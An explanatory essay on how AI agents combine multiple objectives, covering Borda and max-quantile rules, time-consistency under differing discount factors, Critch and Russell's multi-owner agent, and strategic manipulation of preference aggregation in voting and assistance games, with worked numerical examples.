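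They left the complexity of Borda open but suspected that it is also NP-hard, and no later paper seems to have settled the general question. As an objective's return rises from its worst value to its best, its share rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Adding several of these S-shaped curves can produce several separate peaks. The robot's triangle has a peak near each corner, with totals of 1.63 near A, 1.82 near B and 1.68 near C, so a search that only climbs can stop at a peak lower than the one near B.

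Two methods partly solve this problem. The first is a standard search, which finds the Borda winner quickly if it lies on the upper, flattening part of every objective's curve. The robot's winner doesn't, because it ranks near the bottom on energy use. The second is to use the max-quantile policy as a rough substitute. If its share is at least *q* under every objective, its total is at least *q* times the number of objectives. No total can exceed the number of objectives, so the policy earns at least a fraction *q* of the highest Borda total. In the robot's case, it earns 77% of that total.

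### Monitoring five warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses, each of which could be normal, at risk or the site of an incident, giving 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step the agent could monitor one warehouse, which returned it to normal, or do nothing. Each unmonitored warehouse that was normal or at risk had a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 of moving one stage closer to an incident. With six actions available in each state, there are about 10¹⁸⁹ deterministic policies.

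Each objective had a list of warehouses. It lost 1 point whenever the agent monitored a warehouse, and far more for each incident at an unmonitored warehouse on its list. The basic penalty for an incident was between 100 and 250 points. The researchers multiplied each objective's penalties by a random scale, from 0.25 up to the number of objectives. With five objectives, the penalty for the same incident could therefore be 25 points for one and 500 for another.

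One setting had five objectives, each concerned with a different warehouse, and the other had ten, each concerned with a random set of warehouses. The researchers estimated the shares from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten versions of each setting. They range-normalised each objective's return, then computed the Gini index and Nash welfare. The Gini index is 0 when all objectives do equally well and rises with inequality. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so higher is better.

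| Rule | Gini, five objectives | Nash welfare, five | Gini, ten objectives | Nash welfare, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, 80% bar | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, 90% bar | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

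The utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of raw returns, almost ignored one objective. The egalitarian rule, which maximises the lowest raw return and breaks ties in favour of the next-worst objective, did more for the worst-off objectives but still produced unequal results. Max-quantile gave the objectives similar returns, and Borda came close. Plurality, which is not in the table, gave one objective its best possible policy and ignored nearly all the others. With ten objectives, max-quantile was clearly more equal than Borda. Its Nash welfare was slightly lower, but the difference was small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

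The unequal scales put the first two rules at a disadvantage. An objective that loses 500 points per incident will usually look worse off than one that loses 25, so max-min on raw points protects it first. The sum favours it too, because preventing its incidents saves the most points. Both outcome measures ignore the scales. If the larger penalties were arbitrary units, the comparison is fair and the two rules did badly. If the penalties meant that some people really had twenty times as much to lose, it would be reasonable to attend to those people first, and the measures would give the rules worse results for doing so.

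The experiment also did not test the sum or max-min on normalised returns. Those versions would ignore scale too, so the results are clearer evidence for removing arbitrary units than for using ranks instead of scores. The researchers computed Borda with the shortcut for policies on the upper part of every objective's curve. This excludes policies that leave one objective near the bottom, which may partly explain Borda's result.

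Several later papers still combine scores, but they score whole policies. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a family of rules with one adjustable setting, which shifts the rule from the average return, through the Nash product, to max-min. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the generalised Gini function to average returns. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing a statement as choosing one piece of text after another. It uses max-min when the policy always writes the same statement. When the policy chooses among statements at random, it looks for a mix of statements that no group could improve on for its own members using its proportional share of the probability.

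### What does a share of all policies measure?

A policy with a high share is better than most random policies, but this is a low standard if most random policies are terrible. Suppose the robot can take the main road, take the towpath or drive into the canal. On speed, the towpath scores lower than the main road, and the canal scores lower than the towpath by 100 times as much. "Always take the towpath" then ranks above 99% of all policies on speed, although it is the slower of the two sensible routes. In such a case, a guarantee of 37% is very weak.

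The shares also depend on how an engineer lists the actions. Suppose the only routes are the main road, which speed favours, and the towpath, which energy use favours. The shape is a line, and max-quantile picks its midpoint, so the robot takes each route on half its trips. Now suppose the map lists the two banks of the towpath as separate actions with identical effects. The line becomes a triangle, and most of its area consists of policies under which the robot takes the towpath more often than the main road. If the robot takes the main road on a fraction *x* of trips, speed's share is 1 − (1 − *x*)² and energy's is (1 − *x*)². The shares are equal when *x* is about 0.29, so the robot takes the main road on 29% of trips. With ten copies of the towpath, it would take the main road on 7% of trips.

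The town and the objectives are unchanged, but the extra copies make policies that often use the main road rarer, so 29% already ranks above half of all policies on speed. The veto core moves to the same point because each of the two objectives can veto half the area.

The ordinary Borda count has the same weakness. In the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill discusses his remedy, a measure that gives each option a size. Volume in the frequency shape is such a measure, but it gives each copy of the towpath its own size. An engineer can merge exact copies before computing the shares. Near-copies, such as two lanes with slightly different surfaces, are harder to deal with.

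Chooi and colleagues argue that the designer should choose the measure deliberately. In one of their examples, the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1. Ninety-nine voters like only 0, and one voter likes only 1. Under a uniform measure, those two options have zero weight, and Borda may choose a number that nobody likes. One remedy is to weight options more heavily the more utility they bring voters, but this requires the comparable scores that the volume method was meant to avoid. For finite lists of options, Rossi's results show that the veto core can contain a Pareto-dominated option if some options have zero weight. Giving every option some positive weight prevents this.

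Sometimes the number of similar options should count. Chooi and colleagues describe a language model that writes 99 neutral summaries of a debate and one summary that insults a minority. A rule that treats the neutral summaries as copies of one option would choose the insult if a slight majority preferred it. Under the veto core, even a small minority can block the insult, because its members prefer the 99 neutral summaries. That argument depends on people accepting the model's mix of summaries as a fair starting point. The number of times a map lists the towpath is not a fair starting point in this sense, so a robot's designer would need to base the measure on something else, such as how often each route appears in the plans that the separate objectives favour.

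## Can an agent with combined objectives stay consistent over time?

A vote on whole policies settles what an agent should do from now on, but the agent may hold the same vote again tomorrow. If tomorrow's vote selects a different policy, the agent never carries out the one it chose today. An agent is dynamically consistent if its preference today about tomorrow's action is also its preference tomorrow. Pitis gives an example in which two objectives are each dynamically consistent, but their sum is not.

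### Work and play

Suppose an agent either works or plays each day. A day of work earns 0.3 on the work objective, and a day of play earns 0.5 on the play objective. The pleasure of play is mostly immediate, so the play objective has a discount factor of 0.5. The benefits of work come later, so a day of work tomorrow counts for nearly as much as one today, and the work objective has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent scores each plan by adding its discounted values on the two objectives.

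| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The agent chooses the first plan and plays today. Tomorrow it has the same options and the same objectives, so it again chooses to play once and then work. It therefore plays every day and ends up following the worst plan in the table, although it never chose that plan.

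The agent discounts play more steeply than work. Today, it values playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work. When tomorrow comes, neither discount applies, and the agent prefers play, now worth 0.5, to work, now worth 0.3. A delivery robot that discounted deliveries more steeply than wear could put off its maintenance for ever in the same way.

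### Why the discount factors must match

Pitis proves that the problem is general. His theorem starts from Harsanyi's conditions, which make the combined value a weighted sum, and adds two more:

- Each objective is dynamically consistent, and so is the combined preference.
- The rule works for any objectives that meet these conditions, and every objective has some influence.

No rule satisfies all of these conditions if the combined preference depends only on the present state and what happens from then on.

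Dynamic consistency implies that a plan's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the rest. Now take two plans that begin with the same action and then diverge. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the two continuations on each objective, as measured tomorrow. The immediate rewards are the same, so they cancel, which leaves two ways to calculate the combined difference today:

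- Discount each objective's difference and then add: *w*₁γ₁D₁ + *w*₂γ₂D₂
- Add the differences and then discount the total: γ(*w*₁D₁ + *w*₂D₂), where γ is the combined preference's discount factor

The two results must be equal for every pair of continuations. Pitis shows that some pair differs only on objective 1, so D₂ = 0 but D₁ ≠ 0. He constructs it by choosing randomly between two policies, with probabilities that make the mixture and a third policy equally good on objective 2. For that pair, the equation reduces to γ₁ = γ. A pair that differs only on objective 2 gives γ₂ = γ, so all the discount factors must be the same.

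In the example, playing tomorrow instead of working gains 0.5 on play and loses 0.3 on work. Discounting each difference before adding them gives 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02. Adding them before discounting gives 0.2γ, which cannot equal −0.02 for any positive discount factor γ.

A designer could avoid the problem by giving both objectives the same discount factor. Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct rate that every objective should use. But a shared rate can change the agent's behaviour a great deal. With any common discount factor, play beats work by 0.5 to 0.3 on every day of the plan, so the agent is consistent only because it always prefers to play.

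### Weights that depend on the past

In Pitis's own remedy, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. If both weights start at 1, on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Playing is then worth 0.25 and working 0.27, as the agent calculated the day before, so the agent chooses work. Play's weight relative to work's falls to 5/9 of its previous value each day, and the agent keeps working.

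The agent doesn't have to store its whole history, which would make the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the history. It needs one running number per objective:

*y*ᵢ ← *y*ᵢ × γᵢ / γ

The objective's current weight is its starting weight multiplied by *y*ᵢ. Once the designer adds these numbers to the state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again.

The remedy has a drawback, however. An agent that started yesterday works today, while an identical agent that starts today plays, although both have the same objectives and options. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments rest on the assumption that what an agent should choose depends only on what it can still reach. If so, at least one of the two agents is making a mistake.

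The more patient objective also comes to dominate. After ten days, play has less than 0.3% of work's weight. In effect, the first day's preferences determine everything that follows, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. This may be harmless in a robot that plans a single afternoon, but it is harder to defend in a system that serves people for decades, because their preferences change and new people arrive.

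The formula also doesn't determine γ. Changing γ rescales all the weights together. This doesn't affect which action is best at a given moment, but it does affect how the values of situations with different histories compare. Pitis mentions setting γ to the highest of the objectives' discount factors, or rescaling the weights so that they always add to 1. He regards the choice as an ethical question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

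A compromise is possible because the first day's preferences give little weight to the distant future. By the first day's standard, playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth about 3.09, more than working for ever, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent could therefore reset its weights occasionally, though it would play once after every reset. Pitis prefers a gradual version called historical discounting. At each step, an objective's new weight is η times its running weight plus 1 − η times the weight it would have if the agent started afresh. The agent is fully consistent when η = 1 and starts afresh every day when η = 0.

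He tries this on an agent whose preferences shift over the first ten days. After that, it values play only if it hasn't played recently.

| η | What the agent does | Value by the first day's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
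| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At 0.98, the first day loses almost nothing, and the later preference for occasional play still prevails, but only after seven weeks. This is a single invented example that assumes a value for γ.

### Groups whose members discount differently

Economists have found the same problem in households, committees and firms. Jackson and Yariv (2012), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They can share a benefit of 10 now or 15 one period later. Their discounted values average 10 for the first option and 9.75 for the second, so they take the 10. If both options are delayed by one period, the averages are 6.5 and 6.675, so they plan to wait for the 15, but they switch to the 10 when the earlier date arrives.

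Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum has this present bias if it gives positive weight to people with different discount factors. The reversals all go in one direction. The group is more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones, because its impatient members hardly count distant rewards.

Individuals show the same pattern. In a 1992 study by Ainslie and Haslam, most people preferred $100 today to $200 in two years, but preferred $200 in eight years to $100 in six. Jackson and Yariv suggest that one person with several motives may behave like a group. If the motives' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average weight on a benefit in period *t* is 1/*t* (1, ½, ⅓ and so on). This is hyperbolic discounting, where each further delay matters less than the one before.

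Averaging the members' discount factors doesn't work either, because the group can then reject a plan that every member prefers. Suppose one person has a discount factor of 0, another has 1, and the group uses 0.5. The group can choose benefits of 1, 1 and 1 over three periods, or 1.1, 0.4 and 1.6. The impatient person prefers the second plan by 1.1 to 1, and the patient one prefers it by 3.1 to 3. But with a factor of 0.5, the group values the first plan at 1.75 and the second at 1.7, so it chooses the first.

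Jackson and Yariv prove that when everyone's discount factor is different, a collective utility function that is time-consistent and respects unanimous preferences must use one member's discount factor. If a voting rule never lets one member overrule all the others, it produces cycles for some sets of discount factors.

*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports that three quarters of the laboratory subjects who chose on behalf of a group were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third chose as if they were maximising the plain sum. So people do combine preferences in ways that lead to reversals, but this doesn't mean that an agent should.

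Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, think others have drawn too strong a conclusion from the theorem. They distinguish time consistency, which requires the best plan at one date to remain the best at all later dates, from time invariance, which requires preferences to stay the same when every date moves by the same amount. The agent that replans every day with the same weights is time-invariant but not time-consistent. Pitis's agent is time-consistent, but its weights depend on how long it has been running, so it is not time-invariant.

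Someone with a single discount factor is both time-consistent and time-invariant, so individual choices can't show which property a group should give up. Millner and Heal argue that a group can be time-consistent without a dictator if it gives up time invariance, and that time-invariant group preferences are often harder to justify than time-consistent ones. This supports Pitis's remedy, but a designer who adopts it still has to explain why the agent should measure time from one day rather than another.

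### Aims that no single reward can express

Pitis's problem arises even with a weighted sum. Rules such as strict priority and max-min have a different problem, even if all the objectives share a discount factor. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when a designer can replace several reward functions, and the rule for combining them, with one ordinary reward function that ranks all policies the same way. They prove that this is possible only if the rule ranks policies as some weighted sum would.

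A single reward can't always reproduce the ranking given by max-min, which judges each policy by its lowest average score across the objectives. If one policy averages (10, 0) on two objectives and another averages (0, 10), both have a lowest score of 0, so a single reward would have to value them equally. It would then give an even mixture of the two the same value, but the mixture averages (5, 5), so max-min ranks it higher.

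Strict priority can't be expressed as a weighted sum because it has no fixed exchange rate between objectives. If safety comes first and speed second, a weighted sum that counts speed at all will sometimes let a large gain in speed outweigh a tiny loss of safety, and one that ignores speed can't use it to choose between equally safe options.

Skalse and Abate prove similar results for two threshold rules. The first counts how many objectives reach their thresholds, and the second maximises one objective once another is good enough. The exceptions are trivial. A single reward can express max-min if the same objective scores lowest under every policy, and it can express the "good enough" rule if every policy reaches the threshold or none can exceed it.

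The theorem is about ranking every policy, including bad ones. A designer might need only a reward that ranks the best policy first. If that policy always takes the same action in the same state, the designer can easily write such a reward by giving 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise, but this requires already knowing the best policy. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because learning in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

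A similar limit applies to caution about risk, even with a single objective. A designer may prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. Economists usually represent such caution with a utility function that flattens as returns rise. Skalse and Abate prove that no other reward function can reproduce this flattening across all sequences of states and actions, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. One can sometimes do so in a particular environment, but the designer then needs to know that environment in detail.

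Such aims may still be learnable. Special algorithms exist for several of them, and one approach lets the agent take account of the rewards it has already collected.

### When past rewards change the best action

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) describe a robot taxi that starts in neighbourhood A and has three time steps left before it must recharge. A ride in A earns (1, 0) and a ride in B earns (0, 1). Driving from A to B takes one step and earns nothing. The taxi can finish with (3, 0) by staying in A, (0, 2) by leaving for B at once, or (1, 1) by giving one ride in each neighbourhood.

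Like the balanced plan (4, 4) earlier, (1, 1) never has the highest weighted sum, but it has the highest Nash product: 1, compared with 0 for each of the other two.

To reach (1, 1), the taxi must first take a ride in A and then, still in A, drive away. A policy based only on the taxi's location can't specify that sequence. If the taxi chooses at random in A, the best it can do is toss a coin each time. It then gets (1, 1) on a quarter of its shifts and a product of 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.25. With a policy that also depends on past rides, it gets a product of 1 every time. If the taxi ignored its first ride and applied the product only to future rewards, every option in the last two steps would score 0, and the taxi would have no reason to leave A.

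Past rewards can also reverse a choice. Suppose an agent can still earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has collected nothing, the products are 1 and 0, so it should take (1, 1). If it has already collected (0, 10), the totals would be (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so it should take (10, 0).

A single coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 2) would again look better on average, but every shift would leave one neighbourhood without a ride. Peng and colleagues therefore apply the rule to each shift's total and then average the results.

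Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, works backwards from the end of the task. It calculates a value for every combination of state *s*, rewards collected so far **R**, and steps remaining *t*. With no steps left, the value is the rule applied to **R**. Otherwise, leaving out discounting,

V(*s*, **R**, *t*) = max over *a* of Σ Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × V(*s*′, **R** + **r**(*s*, *a*), *t* − 1)

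If the taxi is in B with one step left and (1, 0) collected, its state is worth 1, because a last ride brings the total to (1, 1). If it is in A with two steps left and (1, 0) collected, driving to B is worth 1 and another ride in A is worth 0. If it is in A with three steps left and nothing collected, a ride in A is worth 1 and driving to B is worth 0. So the taxi takes one ride in A and then drives to B.

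There can be too many possible totals to list, so the algorithm rounds each one down to a multiple of some small number. Peng and colleagues prove that if the rounding is fine enough, the policy's expected score is as close to the best possible as the designer likes. The proof requires a smooth rule, under which a slight change in the totals can't cause a large change in the score, so it doesn't cover rules with a hard threshold.

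The running time grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 steps, at most 1 point per objective at each step, and rounding to whole numbers, two objectives give about 10,000 possible combinations of totals and five give about 10 billion. The basic algorithm also needs a model of the environment, though Peng and colleagues describe an extension that learns one.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated taxi with two to five queues of passengers and on a game in which an agent collects resources while avoiding enemies. It had the highest average score in 19 of 22 comparisons with four other methods. With five queues and a rule based on the Nash product, it scored 2.31. The best of the other methods, which also used past rewards, scored 1.18, and the weighted sum scored 0. But with two queues and the max-min rule, the algorithm scored 3.00, while a method that served each queue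 in turn for a fixed time scored 4.07. The guarantee doesn't cover these runs, because they used coarser rounding than the guarantee requires.

Both this algorithm and Pitis's remedy store one extra number per objective, but history matters for different reasons. The taxi's earlier rides are part of the outcome that the rule is used to evaluate, so they affect the next action. In the work-and-play example, yesterday's play brings no further benefit and affects today's choice only because the agent is keeping to an earlier valuation.

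### When the people served hold different beliefs

An agent may also have to change its weights because the people it serves disagree about the facts. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017) drop this assumption in *Servant of Many Masters* and study an agent that acts for two people, such as the joint owners of a robot.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets a value of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

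No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's utility has weight *r* and Bob's has 1 − *r*, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). Whatever the cake's colour, Alice gets it if *r* is above ⅔, Bob gets it if *r* is below ⅓, and they share it if *r* is in between. Two options tie when *r* is exactly ⅔ or ⅓, but however the tie is broken, one of the two people can't expect more than 20.

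Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, by each person's own beliefs, only if at every step it maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(*o*) × E₁[U₁] + *w*₂ × P₂(*o*) × E₂[U₂]

for some starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Here P₁(*o*) is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to what the robot has observed, given its actions, and E₁[U₁] is the utility she would now expect, by her own beliefs. The other two terms are the same for Bob. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the whole cake. If two people share the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

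Small differences in predictions add up. If Alice gives a probability of 0.6 to each thing that happens and Bob gives it 0.5, her weight grows 38-fold relative to his after 20 observations. The new weights apply to every later decision, including those unrelated to the predictions.

The theorem concerns people, since speed and energy use have no beliefs.

### Would those people accept the arrangement?

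Alice and Bob would both agree to the bet before they saw the cake, but only their disagreement about the colour makes it seem better than splitting. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. If the two colours are in fact equally likely, each person averages 15 from the bet. Pitis makes a related objection to a later version of this approach, that it gives the group a worse result when the agent has better information than the people it serves. He would rather make their probabilities agree first.

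Alice and Bob might change their minds if they talked to each other. The bet is better than sharing the cake only for someone who is more than two-thirds sure of winning. If Alice learned that Bob was just as confident of the opposite, she might become less sure and prefer to share. Critch and Russell assume that each person knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their mind. They call this assumption critical and suggest that an agent might first help people share what they know.

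Even people who still disagree may not stand by the deal. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would be better off renegotiating. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach works only if people remain willing to uphold the agreement after its bets are settled. They also note that, unlike in their model, people usually keep some control over a system after building it.

People do accept bets, but usually for limited stakes. The residents along the towpath might agree to lose a small sum if they wrongly predict how often the level crossing will close. They would have more reason to object if each wrong prediction made the robot give less weight to their safety, especially if the robot's owner predicted better only by having more data.

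Critch hopes that such policies will make joint ownership attractive to rivals, such as two nations that might otherwise race to build separate AI systems. The arrangement makes an agreement easier to reach because each side expects to win its bets. But a side that keeps losing them has less and less influence over the shared system, which gives it a growing reason to leave and build its own.

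## Can the vote among objectives be manipulated?

Critch and Russell's rule depends on what Alice and Bob believe about the cake and how much they value it. If the robot has to ask them, either may gain by giving a false answer. Most rules that combine rankings have the same weakness.

Suppose a robot uses the Borda count with two objectives. One has weight 3 and ranks the options A, B, C, and the other has weight 2 and ranks them B, A, C. A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points and B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so the robot chooses A. Misreporting the second objective's ranking as B, C, A takes 2 points from A, so B wins by 7 to 6.

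The first objective can respond by misreporting its own ranking as A, C, B. A then wins with 6 points, ahead of C with 5 and B with 4. If the objectives had equal weights, these two misreports would tie all three options, and a tie-breaker could choose C, which both objectives actually rank last.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that this weakness is nearly universal. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may submit any ranking, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or in some cases a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Theorists call a rule strategyproof if no voter can ever get a better result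 that way.

We can prove this using Arrow's theorem. Given a strategyproof rule, we can compare any two options by moving both to the top of every voter's ranking, without changing their order, and seeing which one wins. Comparing every pair this way produces a combined ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship, so it must have a dictator.

Plurality can also be manipulated. When the robot had five weighted objectives, the footpath won with 9 units of weight against 8 for the main road. Energy use, with a weight of 4, ranks the towpath first, the main road second and the footpath last. If its ballot puts the main road first instead, the main road wins by 12 to 9, and the robot takes the route that energy use ranks second rather than the one it ranks last.

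The theorem doesn't show that opportunities to gain by lying are common or easy to find. It applies only when there are three or more options. With two, a majority vote is strategyproof because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. Strict priority is also strategyproof, because its top objective is a dictator.

Rules that use scores can get around Arrow's theorem, but they can still be manipulated. Suppose speed scores two routes 10 and 8, safety scores them 5 and 10, and the robot adds the scores. The second route wins by 18 to 15. If speed reports 0 for the second route instead of 8, the first wins by 15 to 10. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers rules that use scores when three or more outcomes are possible.

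### Who could manipulate the vote?

A clock has no reason to misreport a travel time, so the theorem matters only when people or training shape the reports.

Someone who controls the list of options can also change the result without any false report. In the earlier example with two Borda objectives, an engineer could add B′, a slightly worse copy of B, just below B in both true rankings. The rankings become A, B, B′, C with weight 3 and B, B′, A, C with weight 2. A now gets 11 points and B gets 12, so B wins. If majorities form a cycle, the engineer could instead change the result by choosing the order in which the robot compares the routes.

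A designer can also manipulate the vote by splitting an objective in two. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman, two moral theories buy votes. Each theory's budget equals its credence, and *v* votes cost *v*². With 60% credence, utilitarianism can buy √0.6 = 0.77 votes, which beats the √0.4 = 0.63 that deontology can buy with 40%. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with 20% each, they can buy 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 votes together and win, although the total credence in deontology is still 40%. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

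### People who teach by example

In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person and learns what that person wants from their behaviour. The two share a goal, so the person has no reason to mislead the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a robot that serves several people with different aims. The robot tries to maximise their total reward, but each person would rather it maximised their own.

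Suppose a café wants the delivery robot to use the towpath on 60% of trips, and the residents want 20%. Each side drives the robot for a while to demonstrate its preference, and the robot copies the average, which is 40% if both demonstrate what they want. If the café instead takes the towpath on every trip, the average rises to the 60% it wanted. The residents can respond by never taking the towpath, which lowers the average to 50%. Neither side can then get closer to its preferred share by driving differently, and the robot is learning from two demonstrations that don't reflect what either side wants.

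Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-6 grid with two simulated people. The robot pooled their demonstrations, inferred one reward function from them and acted on it. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two had similar tastes, but when their tastes were opposed, the researchers calculated a misleading demonstration that served the second person better.

A follow-up with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that such lies are practical to work out, at least for a common family of methods that match the average of the demonstrations. The liar multiplies their own target by the number of people, subtracts what the others demonstrated, and gives a demonstration as close to the result as possible. For the café, the result is 2 × 60 − 20 = 100. An ordinary computer can solve the general problem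 quickly.

The follow-up cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as a real case of exaggerated input. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours, and they lost nothing by sending it extreme messages. As a remedy, Fickinger and colleagues suggest having the robot learn from work that people do for their own benefit, so that anyone who gives a false demonstration gets a worse result from their own work.

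Suppose three people each do one task while the robot watches, and the robot then copies the most common choice, picking at random if there is a tie. You value the three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people choose your second and third options. If you choose your favourite, the robot picks at random, which gives you an expected value of ⅓. If you choose your second option, the robot copies it and you get 0.4. You therefore gain by lying if you care only about what the robot does. But if your own task counts equally, honesty gives you 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying gives you 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Counting your own task reduces the share of all possible sets of three values adding up to 1 for which you can benefit from lying from ⅓ to 1/9.

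If a person's own work counts for enough, they never gain by lying, whatever the rule. For a single choice with whole-number rewards from 0 to M, it is enough for that work to count more than M times as much as the robot's. The person then loses more than M from even the smallest lie, and can gain at most M from the robot's choice.

This condition is hard to meet. In a grid experiment, the strategic person became honest only when their own demonstration counted about 100 times as much as the robot's behaviour. If a delivery robot learns for a week and then works for years, its behaviour counts far more than the demonstration. The remedy suits robots that work alongside people who still do most of the job themselves.

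Honest demonstrations can also fail to reveal a compromise. Suppose two people value three actions at 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, 0.4, 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot reward each person only for actions they haven't chosen before, so that impatient people choose actions in order of preference. The robot then chooses partly at random, favouring actions that people chose early. In this example, it would still pick the compromise only about 30% of the time.

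A vote can create the same temptation as a demonstration. In Korecki and colleagues' traffic-light experiment, drivers are supposed to vote for what they want for everyone, but a driver stuck at a red light has a reason to vote for shorter waits, whatever they think is best for the town. Korecki and colleagues regard such changes of preference as useful feedback, because they can free a neglected road. But their simulated drivers never changed their votes, so the experiment didn't test tactical voting.

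### Modules that spend a budget of votes

Tactical voting can appear without human voters if designers train each module to secure the outcome its objective favours. Ecoffet and Lehman did this with modules for two moral theories. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while their version of deontology, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm the agent causes.

In their first method, Nash voting, each module starts an episode with the same budget of votes. At every step, each module votes for or against each action by any amount, which is deducted from its budget. The agent weights each module's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. A module that has used up its budget has no influence until the next episode. The modules learn by trial and error against each other, and the goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where no module can do better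 by changing only its own votes.

The experiments used versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, with X between 1 and 10. The agent can do nothing or switch the trolley to another track, where it will hit fewer people. In one version, the agent can also push a large man in front of the trolley, and another version adds a button that harms a great many people.

| Version | Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
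|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch, hitting 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Switch, hitting 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Switch, hitting 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Doomsday | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Press the button | −300 | −10 |

In the classic version, the theory with more credence won every time, whether 2 people were on the track or 10. Votes left over at the end of an episode had no use, so each module cast all its votes for its favourite action, however little it stood to gain. When an episode contained two dilemmas and the modules didn't know how many people the second would involve, they saved some votes if the first was minor, and the outcome began to depend on the stakes.

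In the double version, switching is an obvious compromise when X is large, because it is nearly as good as pushing under utilitarianism and much better under deontology. But apart from small glitches, the agent never switched, because the module with more credence could always impose its preferred action. The agent did occasionally compromise when the modules were trained without information about which theory they were facing, because tactical voting depends on that information.

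### Votes computed from Q-values

The second method, variance voting, takes the choice of votes away from the modules. The agent computes each theory's votes from its Q-values and gives action *a* in state *s* the score

Σ *C*ᵢ × (Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − μᵢ(*s*)) / σᵢ

Here *C*ᵢ is the credence in theory *i*, and μᵢ(*s*) is the average of its Q-values over the actions available in state *s*. To get σᵢ, the agent calculates the variance of the theory's Q-values across actions in each state, averages this over the states it visits, and takes the square root.

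The formula follows from Nash voting under the simplifying assumption that a module must vote in proportion to its real preferences and can choose only the zero point and scale of its votes. If each vote uses up the module's voting budget in proportion to the vote's square, the zero point that uses least is the average Q-value. A module that uses its whole budget over a fixed series of states then ends up dividing by σᵢ.

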